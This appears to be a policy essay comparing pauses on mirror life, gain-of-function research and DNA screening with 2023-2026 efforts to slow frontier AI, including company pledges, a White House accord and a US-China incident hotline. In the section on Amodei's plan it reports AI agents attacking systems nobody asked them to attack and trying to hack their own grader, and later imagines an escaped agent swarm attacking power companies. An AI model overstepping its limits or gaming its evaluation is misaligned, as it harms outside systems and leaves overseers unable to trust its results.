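The warning won wide support. Germany's biosafety committee examined the analysis and backed its main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025). In June 2025 nearly a hundred experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and agreed that scientists should not create mirror life. Kate Adamala, the warning's lead author, had previously worked towards mirror cells herself. She said that virtually everyone in the small field had agreed not to build one, according to a news story quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

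People outside that small field are less certain. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* reports that when participants at an October 2025 workshop were asked whether to prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, 42 percent were unsure, 31 percent opposed a prohibition and 27 percent supported one. More than a third did not know how risky mirror life would be, though 80 percent wanted governments to start considering rules. One workshop cannot represent a profession, but the poll suggests that the agreement in Paris partly reflected who was there.

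David Bikard, who heads synthetic biology at the Institut Pasteur, thinks current data indicate that a mirror bacterium could survive in the wild, but says our environment might be toxic to it. A few scientists have proposed making mirror organisms to find out. The immunologists and microbiologists at Paris pointed out that this experiment would create the danger it was meant to study. Researchers could instead place ordinary bacteria in surroundings made of mirror molecules and learn much the same thing safely.

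George Church, a Harvard geneticist who signed the warning, doubts that bans work. He told Harvard Magazine (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025) that limits on recombinant DNA and President George W. Bush's limits on federal funding for stem cell research both backfired because private companies took up the work. The recombinant DNA example is the weaker of the two. Federal money for most of that research never stopped, and investors came mainly because the technique promised profitable drugs. Companies have much less to gain from mirror bacteria than they did from recombinant DNA.

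The hardest disagreement is over where to stop. Chemists making mirror molecules for medicine and biologists building ordinary cells are both unintentionally making a mirror cell easier to build. One group of scholars has proposed points at which researchers must stop and deliberate before going further. A RAND scientist replies in Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* that this would only restrain people who follow rules. He argues that someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe could not do all the basic research alone, so legitimate laboratories should stop early enough that nobody else could go on to build a mirror cell. That would also mean giving up some useful research. In the same exchange, a University of Minnesota biologist who had worked on mirror cells says her team saw no warning signs because none of them knew enough ecology or medicine. She credits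 both luck and self-regulation for others noticing in time.

### Promises so far, and little law

Funders were the first to act against mirror life. The European Union, the United States and China had all paid for mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019, according to Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. Several American funders have since said they will not support attempts to create it, The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports. Pressure from funders also worked in the 1970s, but now, as then, it does not affect anyone with private money.

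International bodies have mostly produced advice. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to define "red lines". The Carnegie Endowment has convened a working group to recommend policies. Its four chairs include the president of the European Research Council and a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The US National Academies also held a workshop, but such workshops do not produce recommendations.

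Binding rules are further off. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND study (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026), urges Washington to begin work on legislation and treaties because both take so long. It puts engagement with China first and warns that an approach limited to American allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. It also notes that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, although Ireland reports that no group is known to be working on one now.

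### Stopping early, and stopping something nobody needs

Berg's group acted when the technique already worked and laboratories were planning the next experiments. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that the first mirror organism is perhaps 10 to 30 years away. This gives governments time to write rules before anyone has invested much in work the rules would prohibit. But the restraint would have to last for decades rather than months, and it is still untested because nobody has yet been able to defect. The 1974 pause also had a natural end, since scientists could gradually measure the risk by doing safer experiments first. With mirror life, the decisive test requires creating the organism.

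In 1974 few groups could make recombinant DNA, but their number was growing quickly because the technique was cheap and easy to learn. No one can make mirror life today, and the first success would probably take a large, well-funded effort by several kinds of specialist. The UN board expects progress on the components to lower the cost and allow a wider range of people to try. Early restraint by the leading laboratories is worth more for mirror life than it was for recombinant DNA in the 1970s, when others could have repeated their work within months.

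The benefits scientists give up by pausing differ even more. Recombinant DNA led to human insulin made in bacteria and to much of modern medicine, so a permanent ban would have sacrificed a great deal and was never likely to last. Mirror bacteria might one day manufacture mirror-image drugs, but chemists can already make such drugs without them.

If a mirror organism would endanger its maker as much as anyone else, mirror life is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side does better by holding back even if its rival does not. Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects that others are doing so, a promise no American government could have made about the hydrogen bomb.

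However, the logic holds only for those who accept the science. Kalra and colleagues expect that an actor might go ahead because it rejects the warnings, or because it believes it could contain the organism or control it as a weapon. The Soviet Union built weapons from contagious diseases after Nixon concluded that such weapons were too unpredictable to be useful.

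## Funding pauses on pathogen research and screening of DNA orders

Scientists who agree to a pause bind only themselves. A government can go further without a treaty or a criminal law, by refusing to fund an experiment or by getting the companies that sell the materials to check who is buying them. The United States has withheld money from risky pathogen research since 2014, and in 2024 it adopted rules to make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders.

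### Making a virus worse in order to study it

In 2011 two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led the team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the team in Wisconsin, and both teams had American health funding. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person.

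People usually call such work gain-of-function research. Strictly, the term covers any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, including harmless changes, and this ambiguity has complicated every attempt to regulate the dangerous research.

Supporters of the research argue that if health agencies know which changes would let a virus spread between people, they can watch for those changes in wild samples and prepare vaccines early. Opponents fear that a laboratory worker will catch an altered virus without noticing and carry it home. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and a prominent critic, said in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* that such viruses "have done almost nothing to improve our preparedness for pandemic". He conceded that safe experiments cannot answer some questions.

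If a laboratory has a one in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills ten million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, and the work would have to save more than 1,000 lives a year to be worthwhile. If the chance is one in a million, it would have to save more than ten. Nobody knows the real probability or benefit well enough to settle the argument.

### Two pauses

A federal advisory board first urged the journals to leave details out of the two ferret papers, then reversed itself in March 2012. It could not enforce either view. According to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the affair showed that the United States had no general policy on experiments that could create a pandemic pathogen.

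In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this type of H5N1 research for 60 days, and they later extended the pause until January 2013. Like the pause before Asilomar, it covered a narrow class of experiments and gave officials time to write rules. The researchers ended it once some countries had settled their conditions for the work, although American funders did not issue theirs until a month later. The most important American condition was that the altered virus could also evolve naturally, because otherwise the experiment would prepare the world for a disease that only the experiment was likely to cause.

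The government's own pause followed a series of accidents in 2014. Federal laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved a deliberately enhanced virus, but they happened in laboratories that should have been among the safest in the country.

On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. (SARS and MERS are coronavirus diseases that had already caused deadly outbreaks.) The White House also asked everyone doing such work, with or without federal money, to stop voluntarily, according to Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments*.

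The pause stopped 21 projects. Agency heads could exempt work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security", and 10 of the 21 eventually received exemptions. The pause had no end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy. That took more than three years and involved two symposia, a contractor's risk analysis and a report from the advisory board.

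NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the agency's pause on 19 December 2017. From then on, a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, would review any project likely to create a highly contagious and highly virulent human pathogen. A project could be funded only if the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic and no safer method could answer the question equally well. The head of NIH, Francis Collins, did not consider this a significant change. The pause still applied to any agency without its own review system, and no agency outside HHS set one up.

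### Four projects in seven years

The HHS panel reviewed only four projects between 2017 and 2024. Two had passed scientific review in 2013, according to HHS, but had been waiting since the 2014 pause. The panel approved both with changes. It approved only the safer parts of the third project and rejected the fourth.

Epstein contrasts this with a survey of biosafety professionals, in which 63 of 361 respondents said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some of them may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. If the respondents understood it, the review system was missing most of the work it was meant to cover. That is plausible, because the panel reviewed only projects that the funding agency referred.

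NIH had funded experiments on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the city where COVID-19 first appeared. At a hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that this was gain-of-function research, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute responsible for infectious diseases, denied it. They defined the term differently. Paul meant research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant research that required the panel's review, and NIH had decided that this work did not. Epstein finds no definitive evidence on whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or a market, and NIH says the viruses in that project were too different to have caused it.

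In May 2024 the government issued a stricter policy for all its agencies. It covered pathogens likely to cause moderate as well as severe disease, and it ended the automatic exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. But it dropped the requirement that a pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein thinks this was a serious mistake, because researchers could now argue that basic knowledge might someday prove valuable enough to justify almost any risk. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

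### The order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the 2024 policy and suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The next month NIH said it would terminate such work in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend the rest.

The suspensions reached well beyond flu and coronaviruses. NIH suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for research on tuberculosis, according to a count by Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for better tuberculosis and HIV treatment. NIH's deputy director flagged another 172 for possible suspension. The order's definition included making a microbe resistant to useful treatments, and drug resistance is a central problem in tuberculosis research.

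The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, set out the permanent rules more than ten months after the order's deadline. It bans federal funding for any experiment on a microbe or toxin that aims to produce, produces or runs a substantial risk of producing one of seven listed outcomes, if the experiment could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a microbe more harmful, making it spread more easily and recreating an extinct one. The policy counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so American agencies may no longer fund it.

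If an experiment might produce one of these outcomes but does not clearly meet the definition, a single independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

Researchers must state in writing whether their project falls under the policy, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. The penalties are much heavier than under the 2017 system. An institution that violates the policy can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life science money for up to five years. Researchers now have good reason to declare or avoid borderline projects, which they had little reason to declare under the 2017 system.

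The definition is still vague. "Significant negative societal consequences" can mean a surge in hospital admissions or lost trade in an agricultural product. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, who wants stricter controls, as saying the policy's effects could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how agencies apply it. He had cautiously supported the order when it came out in 2025, while other experts called its wording too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

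NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until agencies had set up the review body, due by 18 October 2026, and published guidance, due by 17 November. Even if agencies met both deadlines, some projects had by then been suspended for well over a year without anyone deciding whether they were dangerous.

### What the pauses cost

Researchers say these delays hold back work that protects the public. Vaccine developers, for example, need to test a vaccine on an animal that falls ill with the disease. Mice do not naturally catch MERS, so researchers were adapting the virus to infect them when the 2014 pause stopped the work. Some of the first exemptions, granted that December, went to such MERS projects.

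In 2025 ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, led a letter warning that the new suspensions would hamper the development of treatments and diagnostics, and arguing that the research was already closely scrutinized. The society raised the same objection to the 2026 policy, and one of its officers told CIDRAP that the government should instead invest in safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Infectious disease experts gave a similar warning about preparedness in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026).

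These groups have a strong case against the 2025 suspensions, although they represent people whose grants are at stake and nobody can identify a vaccine that the pauses prevented. The 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus and let almost half of the projects resume. The 2025 suspensions covered much tuberculosis research, and because tuberculosis is already widespread, the value of studying it does not depend on a guess about future evolution. A loosely defined pause can halt ordinary medical research while the government clarifies which work it meant to forbid.

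### Private money and foreign laboratories

Funding rules bind only people who need the funding. *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes how Boston University defended a contested coronavirus experiment in 2022, partly by saying that the work had no federal money and so fell outside the rules. The 2026 policy reaches somewhat further by requiring institutions that take federal life science money to report their risky privately funded work every year. It only strongly encourages other institutions to follow the same procedures, and warns that ignoring the procedures may count against them if they later apply for federal money. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require a new statute.

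Epstein suggests using existing law. The government already licenses the possession of certain dangerous microbes and toxins, whoever pays for the research, and it could add enhanced pandemic pathogens to the list. But a court might strike down a legal prohibition if researchers could not tell what it prohibited, whereas a funding agency can use a definition that requires judgement. Vagueness, a persistent problem in the funding rules, could therefore prevent a law from replacing them.

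Research can also move abroad. A virologist who loses an American grant may find a sponsor in another country, or a foreign laboratory may take up the same question with its own money. It is hard to tell how often this has happened, because foreign laboratories have no duty to report such work to the US government. The risk is greatest where a project is cheap and the expertise is widespread. Moving is harder for a team that depends on a high-security laboratory, and NIH's budget is hard to replace.

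American funding has sometimes restrained foreign research too. The 2014 pause held up proposals from Fouchier in Rotterdam that NIH had already approved. NIH also required researchers in Wuhan to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said the American group running the grant had not reported such growth promptly, which the group disputed. The condition gave NIH some control over a laboratory in China, but NIH depended on the grantee to report the growth.

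The 2026 policy forbids federal funding for any life science research in countries of concern. This keeps American taxpayers from funding dangerous work there, but it also removes the conditions that came with the money, so countries that want to continue the work can do so without telling anyone.

### Checking the customer and the sequence

A laboratory that needs a particular piece of DNA usually orders it from a company, which assembles the molecule from a sequence the laboratory sends. The sequences of many dangerous viruses are public, but someone who wanted to build one would still need the physical DNA. The suppliers are therefore a chokepoint, as the makers of advanced chips are for AI. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) call synthetic DNA an "outstanding" chokepoint in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the grantmaker Sentinel Bio.

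To screen an order, the company checks the customer's identity, institution and likely reason for buying, and uses software to compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. Vaccine developers also order such sequences, so a match does not prove bad intent. An expert reviews the order and may ask the customer to explain it. The company can then refuse to fill it and alert the authorities. The sequence makes a dangerous order easier to recognise than a weapons laboratory disguised as a vaccine plant, but judging the order's purpose still requires knowing who the buyer is.

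In 2009 several leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a common screening standard. Its members say they account for about 80 percent of the world's capacity for making genes to order. The standard is voluntary, so customers can buy from companies that stay outside the consortium.

Membership does not guarantee good screening either. MIT researchers reported in 2024 that most of the suppliers they tested filled disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus. AI tools for protein design later exposed another gap in the screening software, and the developers have largely patched it.

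### The price of being careful

Screening costs money, mostly for the experts who examine flagged orders. Suppose a company makes a $10 profit on an average order before screening, flags 2 percent of orders and spends $100 examining each flagged order. Screening then costs an average of $2 per order, a fifth of the profit. The company may also lose impatient customers to a rival that ships without screening. The problem grows as DNA gets cheaper, because the experts' pay does not fall with the price of DNA.

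DNA synthesis companies face a Prisoner's Dilemma over screening. All of them would suffer if someone used synthetic DNA to cause an epidemic, but each saves money by leaving the checks to others. A legal requirement removes the advantage of skipping the checks, which helps explain why the industry supports one. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists that support, along with backing from both American parties, among the reasons mandatory screening has gained momentum. Hopkins also warns of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

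Joshua and colleagues want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent of suppliers screened and 90 percent of those recognised a dangerous order, someone who placed such an order with a random supplier would have a 72 percent chance of it being recognised. But someone who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid the check by ordering from one of them. Joshua and colleagues therefore also want policies and public disclosures to leave would-be attackers uncertain about which companies might let an order through.

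### From a grant condition towards a law

The American government turned the voluntary standard into a condition of its grants. A framework that the White House issued in April 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared they screened customers and sequences, kept records and reported suspicious orders. The framework also applied to makers of DNA synthesis machines, and was due to cover shorter pieces of DNA later. The purchasing rule was supposed to start in late April 2025. A few days later, the May executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

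They missed that deadline. A new policy had appeared by 23 November 2026, when Newsroom America listed it among recent technology news from Washington. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new system as workable but points out that it covers only federally funded science, so a company that sells only to private customers can still ignore it.

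| Rules | Who they cover | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium, 2009 | Member companies | Voluntary |
| American policy, 2024, replaced by 2026 | Purchases with federal research money | Condition of funding |
| British guidance, October 2024 | Suppliers and users in Britain | Voluntary |
| European Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | Suppliers in the EU market | Binding if adopted |

Congress has considered bills on DNA screening since at least 2023, when the Securing Gene Synthesis Act proposed making it compulsory. In 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen orders from all customers. NTI urges Congress to act and says the necessary text already exists, but Hopkins counts congressional gridlock among the main obstacles.

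Foreign suppliers are easier to influence than foreign laboratories. If the United States required everyone who sells DNA to Americans to screen their orders, foreign suppliers would have to comply or lose a very large market. Hopkins thinks this could spread screening around the world faster than diplomacy. The requirement would have less effect on companies that sell mainly in their own countries.

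Benchtop machines that let laboratories print their own DNA are a longer-term threat to the chokepoint. As they improve and spread, fewer orders will pass through a company that can check them. Governments can require manufacturers to screen buyers and build sequence checks into the machines, as the 2024 framework did for federally funded purchases. But a manufacturer may not know what happens to a machine after selling it, whereas a DNA supplier can examine every order it receives. The owner could resell the machine or tamper with its software, and a machine sold before the rules took effect might have no checks.

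## Steps toward a coordinated AI slowdown, 2023 to 2026

An American biologist who ignores the rules on dangerous pathogens can lose public funding. Most frontier AI developers are privately funded companies, so governments cannot slow them by withdrawing funding. Advocates of an AI slowdown have relied on open letters, promises by individual companies and, since September 2026, two unenforceable agreements.

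### Two open letters

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than it for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. No leading developer paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter was published. No government imposed a moratorium.

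The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have restricted OpenAI the most, because its rivals could have kept training up to the level of GPT-4 while OpenAI waited. The letter called for the pause to be verifiable but did not explain how anyone would verify it. Few people who ran leading AI companies signed it, whereas the scientists who called for a pause on recombinant DNA in 1974 included the inventors of the technique.

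Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause "made little sense" in 2023. He thinks the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about safety research, but companies and governments could also have used a pause to work out how to check on one another. That work does not require powerful models, and they still had not solved the problem in 2026.

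In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for building superintelligence and broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely, rather than expiring on a set date. Because superintelligence did not yet exist, a developer could continue working on its current models and say that the prohibition did not cover them.

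### Anthropic's conditional offer

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a paper by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for its research institute. The paper describes how AI was already speeding up the company's own work and argues that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if systems existed to verify a pause and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

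Anthropic's position is that of a player in an assurance problem, who prefers a mutual pause but will not pause alone. Anthropic argued that if one company stopped, another would take the lead and little else would change. If the least cautious developers caught up as a result, everyone might be less safe.

For a pause to be credible, the paper says, several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. The paper cites the INF Treaty as evidence that verification is possible, but warns that verification systems of this kind took decades to build. None of these conditions had been met when Anthropic made its offer, so the offer did not require the company to stop any work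 at the time. It did commit Anthropic to a public position that competitors could test by making a similar offer.

The next month, employees of several frontier developers asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier". Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,171 signatories. It warns that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems, and says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

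They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the smaller company Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing these mechanisms before the government got involved.

The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not yet ask anyone to do so, which probably helps explain why so many senior people could sign. Berg's group in 1974 had asked for less research and stopped its own experiments first. But its members risked only a delay in publishing, while a company that stopped alone in 2026 risked losing customers and investors.

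### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei argued that companies should slow down, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet.

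His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer admits outside evaluators and gives them roughly the access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
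3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, and said that no one could verify later promises about pace without them. But Anthropic invited its evaluators, while a bank cannot send its supervisors away. Regular access also lets the evaluators see a model during training, before the company has finished and copied it.

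Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Musk both expressed support for slowing down. Their support mattered because each runs a company that would have to slow down along with Anthropic. But the agreement that all three companies signed at the White House later that month set no limit on how fast they could develop AI.

### What the companies signed

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. The accord covers the most capable current models as well as any future system that far exceeds human abilities. Its name is misleading because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

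Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

| Layer | Who does the work | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff running the controls | Monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
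| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three and ensure that the company fixes any problems |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord says laws or regulations may eventually make sense, but it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". A scientist who broke the 1976 NIH guidelines could lose a grant, but the accord has no comparable penalty.

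Much depends on whether executives act on warnings from the first two layers. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that, on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings, which came months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The outside auditor and the board committee would make such warnings harder to ignore, but neither would have legal power to stop a training run.

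The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If the companies carry out all four layers, they will make accidents less likely and gain some experience of outside scrutiny, but they could still train new models as fast as they can.

### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

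Four days before the accord, Chinese President Xi Jinping finished a state visit to Washington. The two governments had agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the idea to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's visit. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the first dialogue on AI had already taken place as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Linking the dialogue to trade talks means it involves senior officials who already meet often. It may also put the dialogue at risk if the trade talks break down, and the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months during the visit.

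The official accounts are very short but agree on the main points. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two sides would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November and establish "a communication channel for AI-related incidents". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described the same two steps but called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". China's foreign ministry issued a single page that was "light on details", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Another Chinese statement on the visit added that "AI must be kept under human control", which resembles the two countries' 2024 agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

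A few days later, China repeated that it was willing to continue the exchanges, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

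Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes these steps with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were voluntary and helped rivals avoid starting a conflict by accident. She concludes that none of them is arms control, because they don't limit either country's AI and have no verification or enforcement.

The hotline could still prevent a serious mistake. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from a test in one country and attacked power companies in the other, the second country might think the first had attacked it deliberately. A prompt warning could stop it from retaliating. But the government responsible would have to know about the accident and admit it. The Soviet Union blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on infected meat for more than a decade.

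### Why rival companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would risk breaking competition law, which restricts what rivals may agree on, if they signed a private agreement to slow down. Amodei says only that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

In the United States the main obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or jointly limit output, as illegal regardless of their benefits. If three AI companies agreed not to train larger models for a year, a prosecutor could call this a joint limit on output. Executives who make such agreements can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

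Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that engineers who competed on price would design unsafe structures. The Court replied that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is harmful, because Congress had already chosen competition.

Two antitrust cases against carmakers are closer to an AI slowdown. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. These companies were delaying a safety improvement, so a court might be more lenient with companies that delayed something dangerous. But the cases show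 that competition law covers agreements on the pace of technical progress as well as on prices.

Companies have more freedom to share safety research, agree on methods for testing models and ask the government for a law. Each may also slow down on its own. The July statement and the White House accord both stayed close to these safer activities. The president's presence at the signing would not have protected the companies if they had gone further. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that government officials had known about it and tacitly approved.

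The government could remove the obstacle in several ways. Congress could exempt safety agreements from the law, or impose a limit itself so that companies would not need an agreement. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a legal defence. The Justice Department can announce in advance that it does not intend to sue, but customers could still sue. All of these remedies require the government to want a slowdown, and in September Trump was telling AI companies to police themselves.

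### A six-week delay worth two or three days

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and tie further gains in capability to progress on safety. For the speed limit, he suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors. This would give humans some time to study each generation before it shaped the next.

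He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. By January its researchers will have had six more weeks to improve their methods, which should make the model they train better. Weapon designers similarly kept working during the nuclear test pause of 1958.

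A waiting period has more effect because it applies again to each new model. The group's model gives these median delays if the rule applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

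The estimates for the longer period generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. They are very uncertain, and nobody can test them yet. The comparison between the measures is more reliable than the exact figures because it depends on whether research stops or continues. Anthropic's delay may have been more valuable for showing that a leading company would accept some disadvantage without waiting for its rivals.

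### How much time would be enough?

Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian countries must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it no longer believed it could be built safely. In September he estimated that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

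The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. This difference explains most of the dispute. The United States might have enough of a lead over China to slow down for a year or two, but China would overtake it during a slowdown of many years, so an agreement with China would be necessary. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race anyway, Lifland would have the United States resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Negotiators could start from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group.

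The pause is meant to show China that the United States is serious. The Soviet Union's unilateral test halt of 1958 had some of this effect, though the Soviets gave up little because the halt followed a large series of tests. The United States would give up more by pausing AI development, which would make the pause more convincing. It would also be riskier, because China could use the time to catch up and then refuse to sign an agreement.

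Trump's reluctance to add guardrails rests on the objection that a slowdown would help rivals. Amodei tries to answer this objection by calling for cooperation with China while keeping American export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. The controls protect the American lead, but they also make a deal less attractive to Beijing, which would have to slow down while it was behind and the United States was still restricting its chip supply. China has refused to freeze its nuclear arsenal below the American one for a similar reason.

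Other critics stress what people would lose by waiting. Amodei himself expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a great many people will die for each year of delay. He would accept some delay to avoid a catastrophe, but someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely could use the same forecast to argue for going faster.

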